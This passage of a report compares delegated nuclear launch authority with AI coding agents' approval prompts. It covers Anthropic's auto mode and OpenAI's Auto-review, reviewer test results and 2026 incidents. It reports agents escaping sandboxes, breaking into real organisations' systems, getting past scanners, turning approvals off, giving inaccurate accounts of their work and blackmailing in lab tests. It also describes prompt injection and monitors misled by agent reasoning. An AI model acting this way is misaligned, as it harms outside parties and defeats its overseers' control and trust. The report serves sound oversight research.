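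A variant of the expected-loss rule shows how much difference this could make. Let p be the probability that the warning is real, d the probability that waiting makes retaliation impossible, L the loss the leader sees in being unable to retaliate, and C the cost of launching on a false alarm. Launching at once seems better to him when:

p · d · L > (1 − p) · C

Suppose that L and C are equal. If waiting would probably destroy the ability to retaliate (d = 0.9), he launches when he is more than 53% sure that the attack is real. If delegation reduces d to 0.1, he launches only when he is more than 91% sure.

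Soviet early warning produced false alarms. On 26 September 1983, its satellites reported several missiles coming from the United States, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false. If leaders had believed it, the procedure Podvig describes would still have let them send the preliminary command and wait for explosions, which would not have occurred.

However, delegation reduces d only if enough weapons survive. Soviet planners relied on hardened silos and mobile launchers as well as on Perimeter. Under the assumptions in one document, only about 15% of the mobile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Leaders with such forces may have felt able to wait even without Perimeter, so it is hard to say how much more willing to wait it would have made them. No leader is known to have waited because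 of it.

Russia may now be less willing to wait for an attack to land before retaliating. Its 2020 doctrine allows nuclear use on reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, and a 2024 revision extended this to massive launches of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks the wording may be meant to keep attackers uncertain and that the basic procedure has probably not changed.

### False signals, secrecy and reversal

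Delegating launch authority to deter a nuclear war can also start one. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch by Perimeter was impossible to know but clearly higher in a crisis, when the leadership would have switched it on. Requiring both an explosion and a loss of contact seems to protect against a single faulty sensor, but one nuclear explosion near Moscow, even an accidental one, could meet both conditions by also destroying the communications. Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for a single explosion, presumably taking it for an accident. A crew that followed its conditions literally could not have made that choice, and an automatic system could avoid launching only if its designers had specified how many explosions count as an attack.

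Secrecy undermines one of the two benefits of delegation. A system cannot deter an enemy from killing the leadership if the enemy does not know it exists, and the Soviet Union did not tell the United States about Perimeter. Belyakov's proposal would have corrected this by notifying the adversary. But a secret system can still reassure the leaders who own it, so secrecy does not defeat the argument that they can risk waiting. American pre-delegation was just as secret. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, partly because his secretary of state feared that allies who learned of them would restrict the weapons or expel American forces. In 1964 Johnson publicly denied that such authority existed.

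Leaders who activate delegated authority in a crisis may be unable to cancel it, because they can do so only while their communications work. If the lines fail for some ordinary reason after a preliminary command, the failure blocks the cancellation and also meets one of Perimeter's conditions for launch. Eisenhower's instructions handled a restored connection better, because the delegated authority then ended automatically. They also left some room to correct a mistake after the order, since bombers, unlike ballistic missiles, can be recalled. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* told the commander to warn his bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets.

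### What nuclear states have promised

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise. At the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, they undertook to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. The Biden administration repeated the US commitment in its nuclear policy review in October 2022. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was China's first such statement with the United States, but it is narrower because it doesn't mention the information that leads to a decision or the steps that carry it out. Russia did not join the 2022 promise or the Lima statement.

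A law passed in December 2024 made it US policy that artificial intelligence should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. The other commitments are political, and a later government can drop them without breaking a treaty. In late 2025, a UN General Assembly resolution called on nuclear-armed states to declare that systems using AI would not start a nuclear attack on their own. Neither the United States nor Russia voted for it.

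These commitments all address machines replacing people, but none specifies which people must decide. A general acting on a dead president's instructions is a human in control of a nuclear weapon, and so is an officer in a bunker near Moscow if he is free to refuse.

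## How users turn off approval prompts in AI agents

Some crews and commanders held delegated nuclear authority in case their leaders were dead or out of reach. The user of a coding agent is usually at the keyboard, and the work can wait for an answer. Users turn off approval prompts anyway because they may get dozens or hundreds a day, most of them probably for harmless commands.

### What a permission prompt asks

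A coding agent works in a loop. A language model proposes an action, a program on the user's computer carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses the result to choose its next action. Many of these actions are shell commands, typed instructions that can do almost anything the user could do on the computer. The permission prompt interrupts the loop before the program carries out an action. In March 2026, Claude Code by default prompted the user before every shell command and file change, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

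The user can refuse the action, allow it once, or turn off prompts for actions of that kind. In recent versions, a prompt about a shell command can also include an option to approve the command and let the automated reviewer handle all later approvals in the session, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. This option turns off the prompts for the rest of the session.

The program, not the model, enforces these permissions. A user's instruction to "never touch the database" influences what the model tries to do, but Anthropic warns that it doesn't change what the program allows.

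A prompt often tells the user too little to judge the command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that deletes old build files and recompiles the software. The command takes its instructions from a file in the project, so in one project it deletes only temporary files, while in another it deletes the source code and its history. The prompt would look the same in both cases, so even an attentive user would have to open the file to know what they were approving.

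### Ways to avoid the prompts

Users can create a standing permission by choosing "don't ask again" or by writing a rule in a settings file. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written at least one rule for shell commands, and Anthropic reports that the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A narrow rule is fairly safe but prevents few prompts if the agent keeps writing new commands, which may be why so many users write broad ones. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow the agent to run any program in a language such as Python, which is equally broad. If these are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one this broad.

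OpenAI has the same problem with its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) found that a sizable minority of users inside the company allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed the agent to start another agent with no checks.

The most direct method is to bypass all the prompts. Claude Code has a start-up option called "dangerously skip permissions" that does this, and 25% of interactive sessions start in the mode it turns on. Anthropic tells users to choose this mode only in isolated environments where the agent cannot damage their computer. The first time a user chooses the mode, the program displays a warning and asks them to accept responsibility. It records the answer and doesn't show the warning in later sessions.

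Even in bypass mode, the program asks the user before the agent deletes something as important as the home directory, and starts a two-minute countdown. If the user doesn't answer in time, the program blocks the deletion, whereas a system at level 6 on the ten-level scale of automation would go ahead. Users can turn off this check too, with a setting whose name includes the words "even more dangerously skip permissions".

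Isolation limits what an action can reach, whoever approves it. A *sandbox* is a restricted environment for running the agent's commands. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, describes Claude Code's version, which cuts commands off from the open network and lets them write only to the folder where the agent started and its subfolders. A mistaken deletion can then destroy that folder but not the rest of the computer. These limits also don't depend on a person staying alert. However, a sandbox allows harmful actions as well as useful ones within its limits. Anthropic also considers it laborious to maintain, because users have to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

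Users can also remove prompts without giving the agent more freedom. In a mode for automated jobs, Claude Code refuses every action that would have needed a prompt. This is safe but requires someone to list beforehand everything the job will need. An automated reviewer avoids that work by judging each action as it comes up.

### How Anthropic's auto mode decides

Anthropic released its automated reviewer, *auto mode*, in March 2026, mainly for people who would otherwise bypass approval prompts. Anthropic describes the order in which the program decides whether an action may run.

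The program first applies fixed rules that let some actions run without review. These include using tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read or search files, and actions covered by narrow standing permissions from the user. The agent can also edit files inside the project folder. Programmers normally keep a project under version control, which stores earlier versions of each file, so the user can inspect and undo these edits later.

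Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. In March the reviewer was Claude Sonnet 4.6. It first acts as a fast filter, giving a one-word answer without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. An action that passes this filter runs. If an action doesn't pass, the same model examines the same material again, reasoning step by step, and the second answer decides. Most actions pass the filter, so the slow check adds cost and delay to only a few.

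Suppose a user asks the agent to fix a bug and "clean up old branches", meaning outdated parallel versions of the code. The agent reads the relevant files and edits them without review. It then runs the tests, which the fast filter allows. Next, it lists the branches on the shared server and tries to delete every one whose name matches a pattern. The reviewer should block this because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Anthropic adapted the branch deletion from its internal incident log.

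The reviewer applies more than twenty blocking rules against actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the company, weakening security and skipping safeguards on shared systems. It then considers exceptions and what the user asked for. It treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user approves it.

### What the reviewer knows

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because they could persuade the reviewer that a deletion is safe or that the user implicitly approved it. The crew in the Tornado case, by contrast, had little besides the computer's interpretation of the track.

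The reviewer also does not receive the output of the agent's tools, such as the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker can hide instructions to take control of the agent (*prompt injection*). If a web page contains an instruction to send the user's passwords to some address, the reviewer does not see the page but can still detect that the user did not ask for this. A separate scanner checks incoming material and warns the agent about suspicious passages.

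The reviewer doesn't see the agent's explanations or the tool output, so if the agent proposes to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer did worse on cases of overreaching when it was also shown this material. When it saw only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

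Later versions give the reviewer somewhat more information. It also reads the project's standing instructions to the agent, and before a command that could discard unsaved work, the program checks for such work and passes the result to the reviewer. A user can also restrict the agent in conversation. For example, if the user writes "don't push", the reviewer blocks code uploads until the user lifts the restriction. But when a session grows too long for the model's memory, the program condenses it, and the restriction can be lost if the message containing it is removed. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any restriction that must stay in force.

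### What happens after a block

When the reviewer blocks an action, the program gives the agent the reason and instructs it to look for a safer method instead of a way around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program returns to asking the user for approval. This can be very brief, because auto mode resumes as soon as the user approves the blocked action.

In March, the program ended the run when an agent without a user interface reached the limit. According to the November 2026 documentation, it now refuses the action and lets the agent continue. An agent that makes the same mistake three times can therefore finish the rest of its work. But Anthropic introduced the limit partly to stop agents that repeatedly try to do something the user would not want, and an unattended agent can now keep trying.

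### The March results

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreaching missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and second check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

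The second check makes auto mode bearable by reducing unnecessary blocks from 850 to 40 per 10,000 actions. But it also lets through more than twice as many overreaching actions as the filter alone. Anthropic accepted these additional misses in exchange for fewer interruptions.

The 17% miss rate is about 9 misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The sample also contains no overreaching that went unnoticed, because it came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

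In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code) has not agreed to let it overwrite the code's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the reviewer's instructions, but each attempt did more harm than good. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the first independent test of auto mode, which uses 128 similar requests whose purpose is clear but whose scope or risk is not. Under the current rules, an approval must name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch to overwrite, and normally covers only one action.

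In March, Anthropic acknowledged that the 17% made auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully examined each prompt, though it was a large improvement for someone who had bypassed them all.

### People compared with the reviewer

By August, Anthropic was comparing auto mode with typical users instead of careful ones. Typical users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the March announcement. Anthropic does not explain the increase. Users may have become less careful, or agents may have been proposing fewer bad commands.

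Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits, and attention may not be the only reason this rate differs from the rate for permission prompts. Users can judge a plan by whether it matches what they want, but to judge a permission prompt they need to know what the command will do, and they may not. OpenAI also lists lack of expertise, alongside fatigue, as a reason why people approve commands they do not understand.

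The strongest evidence for the reviewer is the study of 1,053 paid testers, in which the reviewer blocked 89% of the planted commands and people refused only 13.6%. The four cells below are calculated from the totals Anthropic published.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

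The reviewer clearly did better than people, and having a tired person check everything it allowed would have helped very little. That person would have caught only 6 of the 116 commands the reviewer missed, raising the total caught from 89.0% to 89.6% (second row). If people's refusals had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16. The commands that got past the reviewer seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

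Fatigue explains only part of the result. People rejected a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. But even early on, before fatigue had much time to develop, people rejected only about 17%. Anthropic also does not state whether the planted command appeared at a random point. If careless testers clicked through more prompts, they would make up more of the group still being tested after 50 prompts, which would account for some of the decline.

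Apart from the vendor's interest and the artificial setting, the study is limited because each tester saw only one planted command, so it does not measure how the reviewer handles a long task in which the agent gradually goes further than the user intended. A clearly dangerous command swapped in from outside the task is probably easier for the reviewer to recognise than real overreaching, of which it caught 83% in March. A reviewer that blocked everything would also have scored 100%, and Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the reviewer blocked in the study.

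### Evidence from real sessions and outside tests

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

Users chose their own mode, and some switch to manual approval because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's own collection of customer stories, quotes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when he works on live infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if people review commands as well as the machine does. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they do not show how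 often either mode causes harm overall.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, attacked the reviewer for two weeks by inserting harmful actions into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the reviewer and had no access to the rest. The share of attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7% across both sets, and it also improved on the attacks Anthropic had not seen.

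The results look weaker in an independent test. Wu and colleagues gave an agent 682 programming tasks in which the obvious way of doing the job causes harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of the tasks with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval at all. In 102 further tasks, the researchers hid the harm inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run. The harm rates in these tasks were 62.7% and 71.6%, a difference of nine tasks, which could be partly chance because each task ran only once. The agent also finished fewer of the first set of tasks safely with auto mode (44.0%) than without any approval (57.4%).

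Neither the agent nor the reviewer in the test was an Anthropic model, so these figures don't describe the product that Anthropic's customers use, and a weaker pair may do worse with the same rules. The researchers were also promoting their own system, which runs each command in an environment it can restore and shows the reviewer what changed. Harm in the hidden-tool tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9% when this system replaced auto mode's reviewer and the two models stayed the same. The reviewer model could evidently recognise the harm once it had the right information, which the text of a command doesn't contain and a person at a permission prompt also lacks.

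### Auto mode becomes the default

In March, users had to turn on auto mode themselves, and Anthropic recommended it for isolated environments. When Anthropic announced that auto mode would be the default from August 14, it no longer recommended isolation but still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Enterprise customers and customers using the model through cloud providers still had to opt in at first, which gave their administrators time to consider the change.

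On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. It was the default in Claude Code on every plan by 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Manual approval is still the default for runs without a user interface and for organisations that use the settings for American health-privacy law. Administrators can turn auto mode off.

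A new default mostly affects people who never chose a mode. Users who had set bypass as their default keep it, although on some plans the program asks them once whether they want to change. Anthropic had built auto mode for these users, yet they were the least likely to be moved to it. Users who had left the prompts on were moved automatically, including some careful users, for whom Anthropic had called auto mode a regression. Anthropic answers that few users are careful, and the tester study supports this for typical users. But the company could have offered the reviewer as an addition for people who wanted to keep approving commands themselves.

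Anthropic does accept the same risk internally. Its staff told the developer Simon Willison that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode.

### OpenAI's equivalent

Codex relies first on isolation. By default, it has no network access and can typically change only the current workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. It runs routine commands within these limits without asking and requests approval when it needs to go beyond them. The user normally answers these requests. Since April 2026, a setting called Auto-review can send them to a separate reviewer agent instead, but the limits stay the same, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. In Claude Code, the sandbox is a separate option, so a user in auto mode may have a reviewer but no isolation.

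Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 (93%) stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected 7. After those rejections, the agent found a safer way to continue in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. Auto-review therefore reduced the interruptions from 720 to 3.

OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overreaching. This figure is not comparable to Anthropic's 83%, which came from real cases. OpenAI's testers tricked the reviewer into approving commands it should have refused, and the company does not regard it as a guarantee of security. The reviewer never checks what the agent does inside the sandbox, where it can still delete a user's project.

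Anthropic commissioned the only direct comparison of the two products from the company Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection attacks ten times each. Anthropic had not seen the attacks beforehand. The table gives the share that succeeded.

| | Prompts and reviewer off | Automated reviewer on |
|---|---|---|
| Latest Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

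The first column accounts for nearly all of the difference, although Anthropic presents this as a success for auto mode. The Claude models resisted almost every attack without a reviewer, so there were very few left for auto mode to stop. OpenAI's reviewer faced far more attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and it stopped about 70% of them. Both agents used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, without the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer after the test. The comparison covers only prompt injection, so it does not show which reviewer is better at stopping an agent that overreaches by itself.

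Customers can build reviewers too. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, made a prototype that sent each pending action to a small model. The model approved the routine 90% of actions and referred anything sensitive to a person through the messaging service Slack, whereas auto mode normally has the agent try another approach instead of asking a person. He abandoned the prototype when Anthropic released auto mode.

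### How users change with experience

People were already giving their agents more freedom before the vendors changed the defaults. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed how people used Claude Code. New users had every action approved automatically in about 20% of their sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. By about 750 sessions, the share exceeded 40%, Blockchain News reports. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work the agent does after one message from the user), compared with 5% for new users.

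The two trends are consistent if experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when it goes wrong. That would be a move from human approval to supervised autonomy. Anthropic also points out that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so part of the increase may come from users changing the settings to what they had preferred from the start.

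The experienced group is also unusual. The data on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted the agent to have more autonomy from the start, and people who had a bad experience with that autonomy may have left before reaching 750 sessions.

A higher rate of interruptions does not prove that users prevent more harm. They may interrupt to correct a misunderstanding or add a detail, and an interruption cannot undo a command that has already deleted something. In many sessions nobody is watching. Nuro's engineer, who usually has three or four sessions running in auto mode, told Vorwerck that he once started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. It had worked unsupervised until 5 a.m., with only the automated reviewer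 to stop it. He could examine and approve the changes only at the end, before they entered the shared code. He still switches back to manual approval when the agent reviews a colleague's code for him, and checks each review before it goes out.

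## When approval is removed by the AI system or by an outsider

Users and vendors can choose to turn off approval prompts, as the previous section described, but approval can also disappear without anyone in charge of the agent choosing to remove it. An agent may do more than anyone approved, or get around or change the limits set on it. An outsider may make an agent act without its user's approval, much as a jammer takes a drone away from its pilot. In several incidents in summer 2026, people had already loosened the controls, so any account of these incidents has to separate what the agent did from what people did.

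### Agents that do more than anyone approved

Overreach in everyday work usually starts with an ordinary request. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and in another, an agent tried to alter a live database. Both agents had enough access to try, but nobody had asked for these actions.

OpenAI found a similar tendency in GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed for long tasks with little supervision, and shelved the release it had planned for October 2026. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, the model sometimes continued in internal tests without asking the user for permission. It also used outside tools when this was unsafe and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, which users depend on if they let an agent work alone and check afterwards.

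The published reports give neither the failure rates nor the test conditions, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI had relaxed any controls for the tests. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had got better at finishing difficult tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between getting a model to push through obstacles and keeping it within its authorised scope. Earlier in September, OpenAI reported that the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so an improvement in one version may not carry over to the next.

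The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives more exact figures in its *Incident Report*, which covers 122 runs of agents trying to solve a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the exercise. The table breaks these down by model, and the number of Mythos 5 runs is calculated from AISI's totals.

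| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were also part of one sustained effort, in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and deceive its maintainers. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

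AISI itself had loosened several controls. It gave the agents open internet access to download tools and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block hacking. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and the exercise ran without live monitoring. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that the exercise had no permitted solution. Agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed, so that mistake cannot be the whole explanation.

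AISI admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and ended all the runs within an hour.

### An internet connection left open by mistake

Anthropic had also switched off the filters on purpose, but it did not know that its models could reach the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises like AISI's in which the models were told that they had no internet access. A misunderstanding with the company that built the test environment had left the connection open, and the models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

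Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into another company's application, then stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

Anthropic found six such runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. It later found a seventh, from January 2026, in transcripts the first search had missed, and a much wider search then found no others as serious. The rate is low mainly because few runs combined an open connection with a task the model could not solve as intended. When Anthropic recreated such a situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, but only after writing, this time correctly, that their environment was simulated. The 30% rate may therefore not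 apply to real systems.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, saying the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise, but it later withdrew this explanation. When its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run with clearer evidence that the systems were real, the model stopped only if the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop in its original run may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns. People had mistakenly left the connection open, but that doesn't explain how the models used it.

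Neither Anthropic nor the two organisations it first managed to reach had noticed the attacks. In a letter to the company, the office of Rep. Casar of the US Congress complained that the April incident, the earliest then known, had gone undetected for about three months. The office added that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught it. The January incident was not found until August.

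Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every exercise has a solution and to state the model's limits as instructions. An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open. If the model was told "You do not have internet access" instead, that statement becomes false, and the model has to guess what else in its instructions is untrue.

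### Agents that get around their limits

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of a model that got past barriers. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods and had allowed only limited, monitored use of it. In one test, the model was instructed to post results only to Slack, but the benchmark it was working on called for a public submission on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model got out of its sandbox and made the submission, whereas earlier models had given up at that point.

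OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. No harm came of this, but if the submission had revealed a trade secret, the company could not have taken it back. In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions and got past a scanner that had blocked it, and it openly wrote that it was doing so.

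The company does not report how often such cases occurred. But they are better evidence than AISI's that an agent can remove a limit by itself, because here the agent overcame restrictions that people had left on.

After pausing access, OpenAI trained the model to keep track of its instructions over long sessions and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause the work for the user to review. A permission prompt covers only one action, so a user can approve a series of steps that each look harmless and still end up with a result they would have refused.

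OpenAI then replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The test favoured the safeguards because OpenAI had designed them in response to such incidents. OpenAI restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

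In one of the cases the safeguards missed, the model started a second session of the coding agent Codex to use a software tool. It ran that session with approvals turned off, although its user had not chosen that mode and the model could have left approvals on.

An agent can also make an unapproved task look approved by handing it to another agent. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction where a user's request would normally be, so a reviewer that sees only the second agent's session would treat the task as authorised. Anthropic's auto mode therefore reviews a task before one agent passes it to another. It checks again when the second agent returns its results, but at that stage it only adds a warning. Auto mode also has a rule against agents changing their own permissions.

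In the largest known incident, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment during a hacking evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reports that the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July. People contributed to this incident too, by setting the agents an almost impossible task, as Inc. Russia reports.

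California sued OpenAI over its testing on 16 November. The complaint alleges that the company acknowledged at least 80 cases of agents acting outside their limits, according to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*. OpenAI rejects the accusations and says the suit singles it out for risks the whole industry faces. Even if the number is right, calculating a rate would require the total number of runs, and the number may combine trivial cases with serious ones.

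OpenAI detected a later escape much sooner. On 20 September, an agent in training got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run did not end for about another two and a half hours, Mint reports. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Anthropic's newer monitor avoids this delay by blocking the action and ending the task before it alerts a person.

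Flawed training may be one cause of such behaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that it could cheat on. In simulations, the model then tended to break out of its sandbox and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce this behaviour, but does not prove that such training caused the summer's incidents.

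Researchers had already reported models resisting shutdown or oversight in laboratory tests in 2024 and 2025. *Anthropic's Claude AI Achieves Breakthrough on Misalignment* (Baruo, 2026) puts the rate of misbehaviour such as blackmail in simulated dilemmas at 96% for earlier Claude models and near zero for the latest. Critics called such scenarios contrived. The 2026 incidents weaken that objection because the agents affected real systems, although Anthropic found no sign in its own cases that the models had goals beyond the assigned task.

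### Outsiders who get an agent to act

If an agent has to ask the user before running each command, an outsider's prompt injection succeeds only if the user approves the resulting command. If the user has turned off these approval requests, the hidden instruction may be enough by itself. An automated reviewer reduces this danger but does not remove it, as the Trajectory Labs comparison showed for OpenAI's agent.

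In the summer's official accounts, the outsider was an AI agent. During AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 sent files and messages to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. It also tried to plant instructions where other automated systems might carry them out. AISI reports that the most serious attempts failed, partly because people were suspicious of what they received. In several cases, it says, the attempt nearly succeeded, and stopping it depended on human vigilance.

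Mythos 5 did succeed against automated systems in Anthropic's incident. Its software package ran on 15 systems, including a security company's scanner that routinely installed new packages to check them for malware. Anthropic believes the scanner treated anything from the public source hosting the package as safe to install. The model obtained the company's credentials through the scanner and used them to enter more of the company's systems. The public source removed the package after about an hour.

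The scanner had the same weakness as a coding agent with a broad standing permission. Someone had approved a whole class of software in advance, and an outsider could add to that class. These incidents are weak evidence of how often human attackers succeed against agents in ordinary use, because both began with models that people had given hacking exercises without the usual filters.

Defences against outsiders may also cause problems. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training the model to resist hidden instructions, according to Hindustan Times.

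### Keeping the gate out of the agent's reach

A system that has to stop for approval should not be able to change the mechanism that stops it. If an agent can edit its own permission settings, it can approve its own actions, and the human approval requirement works only as long as the agent doesn't change them. The same problem arises if the agent can read the password for a restricted system, alter the record of what it did, or start a second agent with fewer limits. Permission settings, passwords, activity records and the controls for starting new agents should all be kept outside the environment in which the agent works.

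Anthropic asks outside testers to store the access keys for its models outside the test environment and to block internet access by default. It is also building controls to prevent its own employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection. Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, describes banks that have begun to take similar precautions, keeping passwords and activity records out of their agents' reach and limiting how long the agents can work.

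An agent that cannot edit a gate can still influence it by persuading whoever operates it. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the three July incidents, the monitors that read the models' reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Auto mode's reviewer, which does not see an agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three incidents.

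Separation fails if the barrier has a flaw, as OpenAI's sandbox did, or if people leave it open. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, by a manager at a security company, points out that in some of these incidents the limits in the instructions differed from those the technology enforced. Testers can check for this mismatch before a run, and AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access each time.

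Fixed limits will sometimes stop an agent from doing something its user wants, so the agent needs a way either to ask someone who can change the limits or to give up the task. In Anthropic's January incident, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

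## How well people supervise and retake control after the switch

Barriers outside an agent's reach limit the damage it can do, but a person often still has to catch the mistakes it makes within them. The crew of a missile system in automatic mode has the same task. Under supervised autonomy, the supervisor must notice that something is wrong, understand what it is and stop the action in time, so the probability of preventing an error is a product:

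P(notices) × P(understands, having noticed) × P(acts in time, having understood)

In the earlier example with invented numbers, the automation wrongly engaged 2% of harmless tracks, and a human approving each engagement wrongly engaged 0.5%. A supervisor would have to stop three of every four of the automation's wrongful engagements to match the human's rate. The supervisor would need to succeed about 91% of the time at each of the three steps, since 0.91³ is about 0.75. A supervisor who succeeds 80% of the time at each step stops only about half.

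### Noticing that something is wrong

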